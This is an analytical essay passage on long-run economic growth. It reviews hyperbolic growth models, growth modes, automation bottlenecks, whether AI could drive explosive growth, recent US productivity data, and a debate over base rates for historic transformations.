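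Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, defends von Foerster's paper. Rocha discussed it with him and recalls that he aimed partly to show that people should act on population growth instead of waiting for the planet's limits to stop it. So von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. He had also seen that the formula fails badly outside the range of the data. Run backward, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. But the paper did extend the curve over the next few decades with some confidence, and that forecast failed because people's behavior changed in a way no one could have predicted from the curve.

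Later fits have been even closer. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a hyperbola to world population from the year 1 to 1973 that explains 99.91% of the variation. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the data end just after population growth peaked and so exclude the period when the pattern broke down. The measure also counts errors in numbers of people rather than percentages, so an error of 50 million counts the same in the year 500, when it was a quarter of the world's population, as in 1970, when it was little more than 1%.

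### From people to ideas to more people

Before the twentieth century, the population growth rate tended to rise with population size, and the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993. His argument starts from the fact that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. A single discovery can therefore raise output everywhere, and more people make more discoveries. A simplified version of his model follows.

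1. Technology, *A*, improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, *P*. Twice as many people bring twice the rate of improvement.
2. The amount of land is fixed, so output rises less than in proportion to population. Output is *A* × *P*<sup>α</sup>, with α below 1.
3. Whenever output per person rises above subsistence, population grows until it falls back. If α is one half, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting 2% more people at the old standard of living.
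4. Population growth is therefore proportional to the improvement in technology, which is itself proportional to population. That is the hyperbolic rule with *B* equal to 1.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years and ending in 1960. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, so growth rose slightly more than proportionally with population. The oldest population estimates come from a 1960 article, and the economist Robin Hanson has called them "forty year old speculations".

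The third step, in which more output brings more people, stopped working in the richest countries around 1880, when families there began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, describes the whole process as a feedback loop in which more ideas bring more output, more output brings more people, and more people bring more ideas. The fall in family size broke this loop. If Kremer's mechanism had been driving the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterward. It did in the leading economies, where output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900.

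The broken loop explains why growth stopped accelerating but not why it stayed at about 2% a year. To explain the steady rate, Davidson relies on models in which each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, which has roughly offset the rising difficulty. Researcher numbers will probably grow more slowly once population growth slows, and the models predict that growth would then gradually slow as well.

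This account explains more than a hyperbola can, because it covers both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. One difficulty, which Roodman points out, is that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. A possible answer is that a rising share of people went into research, so the number of researchers kept growing quickly even as population growth slowed, though that share cannot rise forever.

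If Davidson is right, the history before 1880 shows what happens when extra output produces extra sources of ideas. He argues that AI able to do research could restore this feedback, but we can't determine from the old growth figures whether it would.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman applied the hyperbolic rule to gross world product instead of population, because he considers output a better measure of the capacity to innovate. Growth in output has also slowed less than growth in population, so his curve avoids the most obvious failure of von Foerster's. He finished the technical paper in June 2020 and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026, with data that end in 2019. His model is roughly

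growth rate = *s* × *Y*<sup>*B*</sup> + δ + random shock

where *Y* is gross world product and δ allows for a constant rate of loss, such as skills that people forget. The shocks represent events like the Black Death or the fall of Rome. A shock has lasting effects in this model, since a smaller economy also grows more slowly afterward.

Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about three and a half times. He then simulates 10,000 histories, all starting in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each. Early luck greatly affects when growth accelerates. In the median simulation, output reaches infinity in 1527. In a sample of twenty that he plots, output reaches infinity by 3000 BC in one and still has not by AD 5000 in others. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

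When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The modeled chance that no explosion ever happens is 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>.

That last figure deserves no weight as a forecast. Roodman notes that his simulations allow for random events and for imprecise estimates of *s*, *B* and δ, but not for the model having the wrong structure. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a wrong structure would matter more than everything the simulations measure. The date also depends on which data he uses. With estimates going back to one million BC, the median year becomes 2041 if he uses one figure per decade after 1950, and 2060 if he uses one per year.

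Roodman also backtested his model, checking how well it would have predicted past output. He fitted it only to data up to 1700, simulated the next 120 years many times and compared the results with actual output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. When he repeated the test for other dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile of the simulations, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier burst of growth. For the four most recent dates, all since 1990, actual output was at low percentiles.

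If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, without runs of high or low values. The chance that three particular consecutive results would all exceed the 90th percentile is one in a thousand, and the chance of such a run anywhere among the 14 is about 1%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

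The pattern of errors is easier to see with a smooth version of the curve. With *B* at 0.55 and the curve reaching infinity in 2047, the growth rate at any moment is about 1.82 divided by the number of years left until then. The table compares the average growth rates this formula gives with actual growth in Roodman's series.

| Period | Growth per year on the curve | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
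| 500–1000 | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.24% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.50% | 0.31% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.9% | 3.4% |

Growth was below the curve in every period before 1820, above it in every period from 1820 to 1973, and below it again afterward. The gap has widened since the end of Roodman's data. Output rose by about 18% between 2019 and 2025, whereas the curve implied a rise of about 55%. The pandemic explains some of that shortfall, but far from all of it.

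The projected date of infinite output changes a great deal if the calculation starts from the current growth rate instead of the current level of output. At 3% growth a year, the same value of *B* puts that date about 61 years away (1.82/0.03), in the late 2080s. If growth is still 3% next year, the projected date will be a year later.

An even simpler extrapolation has already failed. Davidson notes that in Roodman's series growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, or one thirteenth as long. If the third had also taken one thirteenth as long as the one before it, or about forty years, growth would have reached 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, before 1950.

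### One long acceleration or a few jumps?

The errors in the table look like those produced by fitting a smooth curve to data with a sudden jump. Garfinkel raises this possibility in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that the early data are too poor to distinguish a steady acceleration from a few separate jumps. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but it may not have been rising steadily for thousands of years beforehand.

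The figures for the Middle Ages support his view. Given the likely errors, population growth between 500 and 1500 could have been anywhere from zero to 0.2% a year. On the smooth curve, output grows by an average of 0.19% a year over the same period, which is just possible. But a constant rate of 0.1%, with no acceleration, is also possible and is nearer the middle of the range.

Estimates for earlier periods are even weaker. Roodman used population to fill gaps in the income data, so the early output series is mostly a population series. Filling gaps by formula also tends to make growth look smoother than it was. Researchers can't easily check the pattern in a second case, either. The Americas would make a natural comparison because they developed separately from Eurasia until 1492, but Roodman found their population series too short and uncertain to use.

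In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman largely accepted the point about data, writing that the figures are "so bad" that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than an ordinary verbal debate. He still defended writing down a precise model, because a model that specifies how large the errors should be can fail a test, as his did for the nineteenth century. Without that specification, someone can fit a curve to any shape, including "the Manhattan skyline", by calling every departure from it an error.

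Hanson worked out the main alternative in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998). A growth mode is a long period with its own roughly constant growth rate, and Hanson describes the last two million years as three such modes: hunting, farming and industry. In one version of his model, world output is the sum of several parts that each grow exponentially, and the fastest-growing part starts too small to notice.

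An invented example shows how this produces an acceleration. Suppose one part of an economy starts at 1,000 units and doubles every 1,000 years, while another starts at 1 unit and doubles every 50 years. At first the whole economy grows by about 0.07% a year. After 500 years the slower-growing part has reached 1,414 units and the faster-growing part 1,024. After 1,000 years the faster-growing part makes up nearly everything, and the economy grows by about 1.4% a year. Growth has become twenty times faster, although neither part ever sped up. It will now stay at about 1.4%, whereas a hyperbola fitted to the first 600 years would have predicted infinite output within a finite time.

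Hanson estimated that each growth mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He thought this "weakly suggests" that a new mode could appear within a century, with a doubling time of days. By 2025, output was about 117 times its 1820 level. If the industrial mode began around 1820, one or two more doublings would bring its total growth to a few hundredfold, which would take 25 to 50 years at recent rates.

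However, three modes have only two transitions between them, so any regularity in their size or timing comes from two cases. The result also depends on how fast the industrial mode is taken to be. World output doubled in the 19 years before 2019, so a mode a hundred times faster would double it in about ten weeks. Hanson's 2000 version, which replaced the 1998 paper, projected two weeks or less.

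Karnofsky answers Garfinkel in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. He considers the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration, and argues that his case depends little on it. If history consists of separate growth modes, then growth has jumped before and could jump again. He quotes Hanson's remark that even in a slow new mode, with output doubling every two years, output would double twenty times in forty years, about a millionfold increase. Karnofsky admits that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern and that his case would be somewhat weaker without steady acceleration.

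He is right that both patterns leave room for another jump, but they support different expectations about the present. If growth has been accelerating all along, the steady growth of the last century is the exception, and a return to acceleration would need no special explanation. If history is instead a series of modes, steady growth is normal and can last for thousands of years, as it did in the farming mode. Another jump would then need a new cause, as the earlier jumps did, and we can't tell from the growth figures whether one is near. The nineteenth-century results in Roodman's backtest fit the second pattern better, at least for the Industrial Revolution, and so does the steady growth of the richest countries since then.

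### What can an impossible forecast still tell us?

Output cannot be infinite, so every hyperbolic curve has to fail before the date when it reaches infinity, and Roodman does not treat 2047 as a prediction. He suggests several ways to read the result. Inventions take time to spread, for example, whereas in the mathematics they spread instantly. With delays, output would become extremely large but remain finite. In another version of his model, economic activity uses up natural resources, and the explosion turns almost at once into a collapse.

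Roodman also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard such infinities as signs of an approaching "change of regime", much as water changes when it boils. World population fits that description in a way, since its pattern of growth did change before 2026, but the change was a slowdown. A trend that reaches infinity on a certain date must break by then, but this doesn't show whether explosion, stagnation or collapse will follow.

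Curves that bend upward like this are also easy to find. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette report faster-than-exponential growth in American share prices since 1790, as well as in population and output. Nobody expects share prices to become infinite, as extrapolating that curve would imply.

Roodman's better argument comes from economic theory. Robert Solow's standard growth model assumes that technology and the number of workers grow at fixed rates, so the steady growth it predicts comes from its assumptions. Roodman shows what happens if people can invest output in technology and the workforce as well as in capital.

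1. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output.
2. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice the labor, equipment and skills would double output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4.
3. The next generation has four times as much to invest and adds four units to each input, raising it from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, from 4 to 36.

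Output first grew fourfold and then ninefold. In a system like this, growth almost always speeds up or dies away rather than staying constant. It can speed up even when new ideas are getting harder to find, if the resources for finding them grow fast enough.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* emphasizes that the result depends heavily on the returns to investment. In a simple model where output depends only on things people can accumulate, returns slightly above one send output to infinity, while returns slightly below one make growth fade. No historical data are precise enough to show which case holds. Families also no longer have more children as they get richer, so one of the inputs in Roodman's example no longer grows as output does.

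Economists who forecast from recent data expect no unusual growth. Davidson cites a survey in which experts expected output per person worldwide to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and mentioned neither the longer record nor advanced AI. Their answers therefore depend partly on the period the data covered, as the date of 2047 does.

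Davidson gives more weight to the recent record for the next few decades, because the data are better, and more to the long record for the distant future. He concludes that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible by 2100. This seems fair. Growth has risen far above its earlier rate at least once, so a century of steady 2% growth does not rule out another rise. Kremer's loop is a believable explanation for that rise, and it implies a condition under which growth might rise again. The date of 2047 has much less support, because Roodman's model produces it on the assumption that a larger economy still grows faster, and that has not been true in the leading economies for more than a hundred years.

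## Did electricity, computers and the internet speed up growth, and is AI different?

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. During that time Americans adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and people called most of these revolutionary. The economist Charles Jones starts from this record in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), though he accepts that automating intelligence could speed up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that "apparently none of these innovations changed" the country's long-run growth rate.

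This precedent is stronger evidence than a list of failed predictions, because these technologies succeeded. Electric power reached almost every home and factory, yet growth stayed close to 2% a year.

Growth rose from an average of about 1.8% a year between 1870 and 1929 to about 2.2% afterward. Some of these technologies may therefore have raised the growth rate a little, and a difference of that size leaves people about 45% richer after eighty years. But no change in growth since 1870 has been comparable to the one that came with industrialization.

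### Steam, electricity and computers

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at roughly 0.4 percentage points a year in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, about a hundred years after James Watt improved the engine. On these estimates, steam explains only part of the growth that followed, even though it is the technology people most often associate with the Industrial Revolution. The rest had to come from other inventions and from changes in how people worked.

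Electricity also took decades to affect productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why American factories were slow to benefit. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. A typical factory had one large steam engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

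The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft, and factories could be lighter and single-story. Few owners wanted to scrap a usable building, so the change took until the 1920s, when productivity in manufacturing rose sharply.

There is some evidence that electricity had a lasting effect on growth. The economist Thomas Philippon, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, argues that productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage. In 130 years of American data he finds only one break, around 1930, when the yearly amount increased after industry had adopted electricity on a large scale. British data show earlier breaks, in the late seventeenth century and around 1830. If Philippon is right, a major technology can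 permanently increase the amount added each year. The percentage growth rate would still gradually fall afterward, because adding 2 units to 100 is 2% growth, while adding 2 units to 200 is 1%.

Computers seemed to have even less effect at first. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The gains appeared in the following decade. According to Syverson (2026), American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then slowed, to only about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Nine years at 3% instead of 1.5% would leave output per hour about 14% higher. That is a large gain, but growth did not stay at the higher rate.

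A few economists had expected this before the boom ended. In a May letter, the San Francisco Fed (2001), part of the US central bank, wrote that information technology might be just the latest in a series of revolutions that included electricity, the engine and modern medicine. On that view, each revolution helps sustain long-run growth, and looking for a higher trend "may be misplaced".

### Why the gains come late

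A company that buys a new machine often has to retrain its staff and redesign its work before the machine is worth much. Syverson explains how this distorts the productivity figures. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it assigns ten of them to work out how to use AI. Output falls to 90 units a day, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten are building something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count a better way of organizing an office as investment, though they would count a new office.

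Later the ten return to production, and with the new methods the firm makes 120 units. The figures now overstate productivity growth, because they count the whole increase as a productivity gain and leave out the earlier investment behind it. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that the understatement could last well over a decade for earlier technologies.

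The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude too much from a few years of weak productivity growth. It also makes claims about AI harder to refute, because a believer can attribute low growth to investment and high growth to the returns on that investment. The explanation is more useful if its supporters specify in advance how long the low growth should last.

The best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as better language models, from developing useful products and from the slow process of people and organizations adopting those products and changing how they work. Hospitals, courts and factories change more slowly than research laboratories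 can. Where mistakes are dangerous, people also need to know how a system fails before they can rely on it. They therefore expect the economic effects to unfold over decades.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argued that AI is already spreading faster than this account implies, because individual workers start using it without waiting for their institutions. He also argued that AI systems able to do AI research could overcome many of the obstacles that slow ordinary technologies.

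Alexander's point about speed is partly right. A worker in 1900 couldn't start using an electric motor without asking the factory owner. But the factories David studied had motors for years before they gained much from them, so the number of users doesn't measure how much organizations have changed. Alexander's argument about AI research is more important, because it concerns something no earlier technology could do.

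### A bottleneck example

Even a technology that everyone has adopted can speed up only the tasks it performs. Suppose a company spends 100 hours on each kitchen it builds, with 90 hours for design, ordering and paperwork and 10 for installation. With 1,000 hours of labor a week, it completes 10 kitchens.

1. AI takes over the 90 hours of office work and does it instantly at no cost.
2. Each kitchen now needs only the 10 hours of installation.
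3. If all the office staff become installers, 1,000 hours of labor produce 100 kitchens a week.

Output has risen tenfold, and no further improvement in the AI can raise it again. In general,

largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − share of the work automated)

Automating half the work at most doubles output, while automating 99% can multiply it by 100. If AI did the office work ten times faster instead of instantly, each kitchen would take 19 hours and output would rise only 5.3-fold. If none of the office staff could learn to install kitchens, output would stay at 10 kitchens a week.

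The limit applies to the total gain, not its speed. If a whole economy achieved a tenfold gain over fifty years, growth would average 4.7% a year. Over ten years it would average 26%, close to the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Either way, growth would then fall back unless people found ways to automate the remaining tenth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*., apply the same idea to the American economy, but allow for some flexibility between tasks. Their measure of this flexibility is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is zero, people need the products of all tasks in fixed proportions, as with kitchens and installation. A higher σ means that more of one product can partly make up for a shortage of another. If machines do some tasks without limit and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by

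(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

where *s* is the automated tasks' share of total spending. The table gives the results for three values of σ, including Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3.

| Tasks automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (about a third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
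| 90% of the economy | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The first two rows are surprisingly low. Unlimited free software would raise output by 1% or 2%, and unlimited free thinking by less than 20% at the preferred value of σ. But the last row shows that these estimates depend heavily on σ, which nobody can measure precisely. The formula also assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over produce nothing elsewhere. In the kitchen example, the entire gain came from moving those workers, so the formula probably understates the long-run effect.

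History gives some support to the idea that a huge improvement in one technology or industry can have a much smaller effect on the whole economy. Charles Jones notes that the computing power on an ordinary desk is about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones describes a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine in 2018. Food became so cheap that agriculture shrank from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent, so further progress in farming now adds little to overall growth. As an industry becomes very productive, people spend a growing share of their money on things that are still hard to produce, such as medical care.

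The same happens within a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, according to Charles Jones's slides for a February 2026 talk. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans, and faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable.

### What the bottleneck model predicts

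Growth may not stay at 2% even with bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas lead to more automation and automation leads to more new ideas, under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

In one version, machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

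If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year, but if machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower version of the simulation, growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so we couldn't tell from steady or slowly rising growth over the next few decades which one is coming.

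The historical measurements behind the simulation are weak. To measure how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when companies automated them. They call this a "heroic measurement". From it they conclude that, across private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The dates in the simulation depend on these figures, but the bottleneck argument doesn't.

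*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. An economist and an AI researcher can agree about what next year's systems will do and still disagree widely about growth if one expects the remaining tasks to take fifty years to automate and the other expects five.

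### Would growth have slowed without these technologies?

The steady trend shows that growth did not rise much after electricity or computers arrived, but not what growth would have been without them. Charles Jones raises the possibility that the great inventions of the past 150 years "*kept* growth from slowing".

There are reasons to think so, since it has taken ever more researchers to keep technology improving at the same pace. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) finds that rising levels of education have also lifted American growth since the 1950s. That boost is temporary too, because people can't spend their whole lives at school. The steady 2% may therefore be the result of a series of temporary boosts, not a natural rate to which economies return.

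This makes the precedent less reassuring for anyone who expects 2% growth to continue by itself, but it gives little support to the prediction of a transformation. If electricity and computers only kept growth at 2%, AI might do the same for another few decades. Charles Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible, and it is one version of what he describes as "business as usual". Anyone who expects faster growth has to show that AI can do something earlier technologies could not.

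### What if AI can replace workers and researchers?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI able to do most human work would differ from every earlier technology because investment in it could increase the supply of labor. Labor has always limited how fast an economy grows, because investment can add machines but not people. Electric motors and spreadsheets didn't remove that limit because they replaced only particular kinds of work, such as muscle power and clerks' arithmetic, and couldn't learn other jobs.

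They estimate how cheap such an AI worker would have to be. Their simple model leaves out technological progress entirely and assumes that AI does a person's work equally well. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the cost of building one AI worker is at most

$150,000 × (savings rate)<sup>10/7</sup>

At a savings rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on the price of AI hardware in 2023 and a rough figure for the computing power of the human brain, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

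The match shows that explosive growth is only just possible at ordinary rates of saving. If replacing a worker took ten times as much computing power, the economy would reach the limit only if people saved their entire income, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary by much more than a factor of ten. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the fact that hardware keeps getting cheaper. The assumption that AI could do all the work, including physical work, is harder to defend, since a $15,000 computer can't install a kitchen without a robot.

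In their other main argument, which concerns research, they combine investment in AI workers with an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. In this version, growth accelerates if doubling the number of machines and AI workers raises output by at least 60%, not counting the effect of new ideas from the AI researchers. Many economists would expect output to double, so the condition is not very demanding.

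The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the estimate comes from a period when human researchers were scarce. It expects the value of each additional researcher to fall toward zero as AI makes them abundant. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* similarly argues that more researchers speed up progress only if they can usefully divide the work and do the parts at the same time, but some steps depend on the results of others. Its author still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, though perhaps with a delay.

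Experiments can also take time. Benjamin Jones observes that if an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people to build one. He doubts that automation alone can do much for travel. Self-driving cars free the driver but don't get anyone across town faster, and adding more of them might slow traffic. To raise productivity there by 30% a year, someone would have to keep inventing faster ways to travel. His points about colliders and cars still hold. When he wrote, he saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work, but AI's research results in 2026 have made that judgment out of date.

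Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report Benjamin Jones was reviewing, replied that output could rise a great deal before such limits mattered. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. If AI let everyone live like them within 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year, even without any new kind of product. AI could also give everyone expert medical, legal and business advice, and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. This reply is stronger for advice than for the rest of what rich people buy, because they spend much of their money on other people's time and on large homes in desirable places, where AI can't make room for everyone.

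Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) have since examined research automation more formally in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*. They model an economy with several kinds of research that help one another. Better software speeds up research on computer chips, for example, and better chips allow more software research. Higher output also funds more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

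In their simulation, AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. They call the simulation simple and fitted it to recent trends in AI, and the six-year result requires those trends to continue under conditions nobody has observed. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulation also explodes as the last human tasks disappear, and the two studies differ mainly over how long this takes.

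Other economists doubt that automating research would be enough by itself. Trammell and Korinek review a wide range of growth models and conclude that the growth rate would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, including building more machines. Automating research would speed up this rise but "may not produce it in isolation". If they are right, robots matter at least as much as AI scientists, and growth might be only moderately faster if AI makes discoveries while people still build the factories.

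Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against putting much confidence in that number, partly because regulation could slow AI and partly because they are applying economic models far outside the conditions they have been tested in. The arguments above show that AI could differ from electricity in a way that matters for growth. But current AI systems lack some of the abilities the economic models assume, so we can't yet fully test whether it does.

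### What do the productivity figures show?

Syverson calculates that American output per hour has risen by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. If the faster rate lasted ten years, output per person would be about 7% higher than otherwise. But 2.2% is well within the normal range. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), output per hour grew by an average of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007.

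AI probably did not start the acceleration, which began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when investment in AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. Syverson thinks AI could be contributing now, since by 2025 spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to show clearly in national investment figures.

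Syverson finds that industries where more companies had adopted AI by 2025 tended to have a larger rise in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with low adoption but a large rise. Excluding it makes the relationship more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that dropping a case because it doesn't fit is statistically risky.

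Quarterly productivity figures are revised too much to settle the question. The table shows revisions to the official estimates for three recent quarters, as reported in CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* and Quartz (2026).

| Quarter | Earlier estimate of productivity growth (annual rate) | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
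| July–September 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The 5.2% figure is weak evidence of an AI boom, because business output grew at an annual rate of only 1.0% two quarters later, in the first quarter of 2026. Annual figures are steadier, with productivity growth of 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025.

Revisions can change even the longer averages. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because new data showed that Americans had worked fewer hours than previously estimated. This 0.2-point revision is more than a quarter the size of the acceleration that economists are trying to explain.

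Official statistics are good enough to test the boldest forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth starts at 4.2% a year, and the United States is growing much more slowly than that. A working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, gives scenarios for 2030 (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026). In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. The mildest effect could easily go undetected in official statistics for years because the revisions are so large, but growth of 15% would be obvious.

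## Which base rate applies to AI?

Growth figures can't yet settle whether AI will bring a transformation, so the answer still depends heavily on the prior. In 2024 deBoer argued that this prior should be tiny, and Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. DeBoer's method gives 0.03% and Alexander's gives about 30%, and neither uses any information about AI. They were estimating the probability of slightly different events, but most of the thousandfold gap comes from how they counted.

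### One lifetime out of 300,000 years

DeBoer was attacking the historian Yuval Noah Harari for announcing that AI would soon bring the most consequential revolution in history. DeBoer's calculation has three steps.

1. The human species is about 250,000 years old. If it lasts another 50,000 years, its history will span 300,000.
2. A long life covers about 100 of those years.
3. So the chance that a given life overlaps with the most important period is 100/300,000, or 0.033%. (DeBoer wrote 0.33%, a slip that Alexander pointed out.)

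DeBoer allows that we could live in a special time, but he calls this "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence". He takes the name of his rule from cosmology, where the Copernican principle holds that humans don't occupy a privileged place in the universe. The principle has limits even there. A random point in the universe would almost certainly lie in empty space, but that is no reason to doubt that we live on a planet.

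The division in step 3 is valid only if every century is equally likely to be the important one. The two known transformations, farming and industry, both began within the last 12,000 years, which is 4.8% of the 250,000-year human past. If transformations fell at random across that past, the chance of both landing in this period would be 4.8% of 4.8%, or about 1 in 430. It is much more plausible that recent centuries have been more likely than early ones to bring such changes. Counting language and the control of fire as equally important would add two much earlier transformations, but it would also make transformations more frequent.

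Alexander makes the same point with disasters. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. On deBoer's reasoning, the chance that this moment would fall in his lifetime was well under one in a thousand. Alexander picked the example knowing how it would turn out, so the coincidence is less striking than it looks. Still, nuclear war only became possible once nuclear weapons existed, so the moment was not equally likely to fall at any point in human history.

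DeBoer also asks about the "most important" period, and there can be only one of those, while transformations can happen more than once. Two transformations in 2,500 centuries is a rate of 0.08% a century, so even if all centuries were alike, his figure would be too low a base rate for whether AI will bring another.

### Counting by people or by progress

Alexander, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, distinguishes three kinds of event. Asteroid strikes are equally likely in any year, so deBoer's division is correct for them. The greatest playwright is equally likely to be any person who has ever lived, and about 7% of those people are alive now. Alexander argues that the greatest invention is most likely to come when technology and the economy are advancing quickly, so he assigns equal probability to equal amounts of progress.

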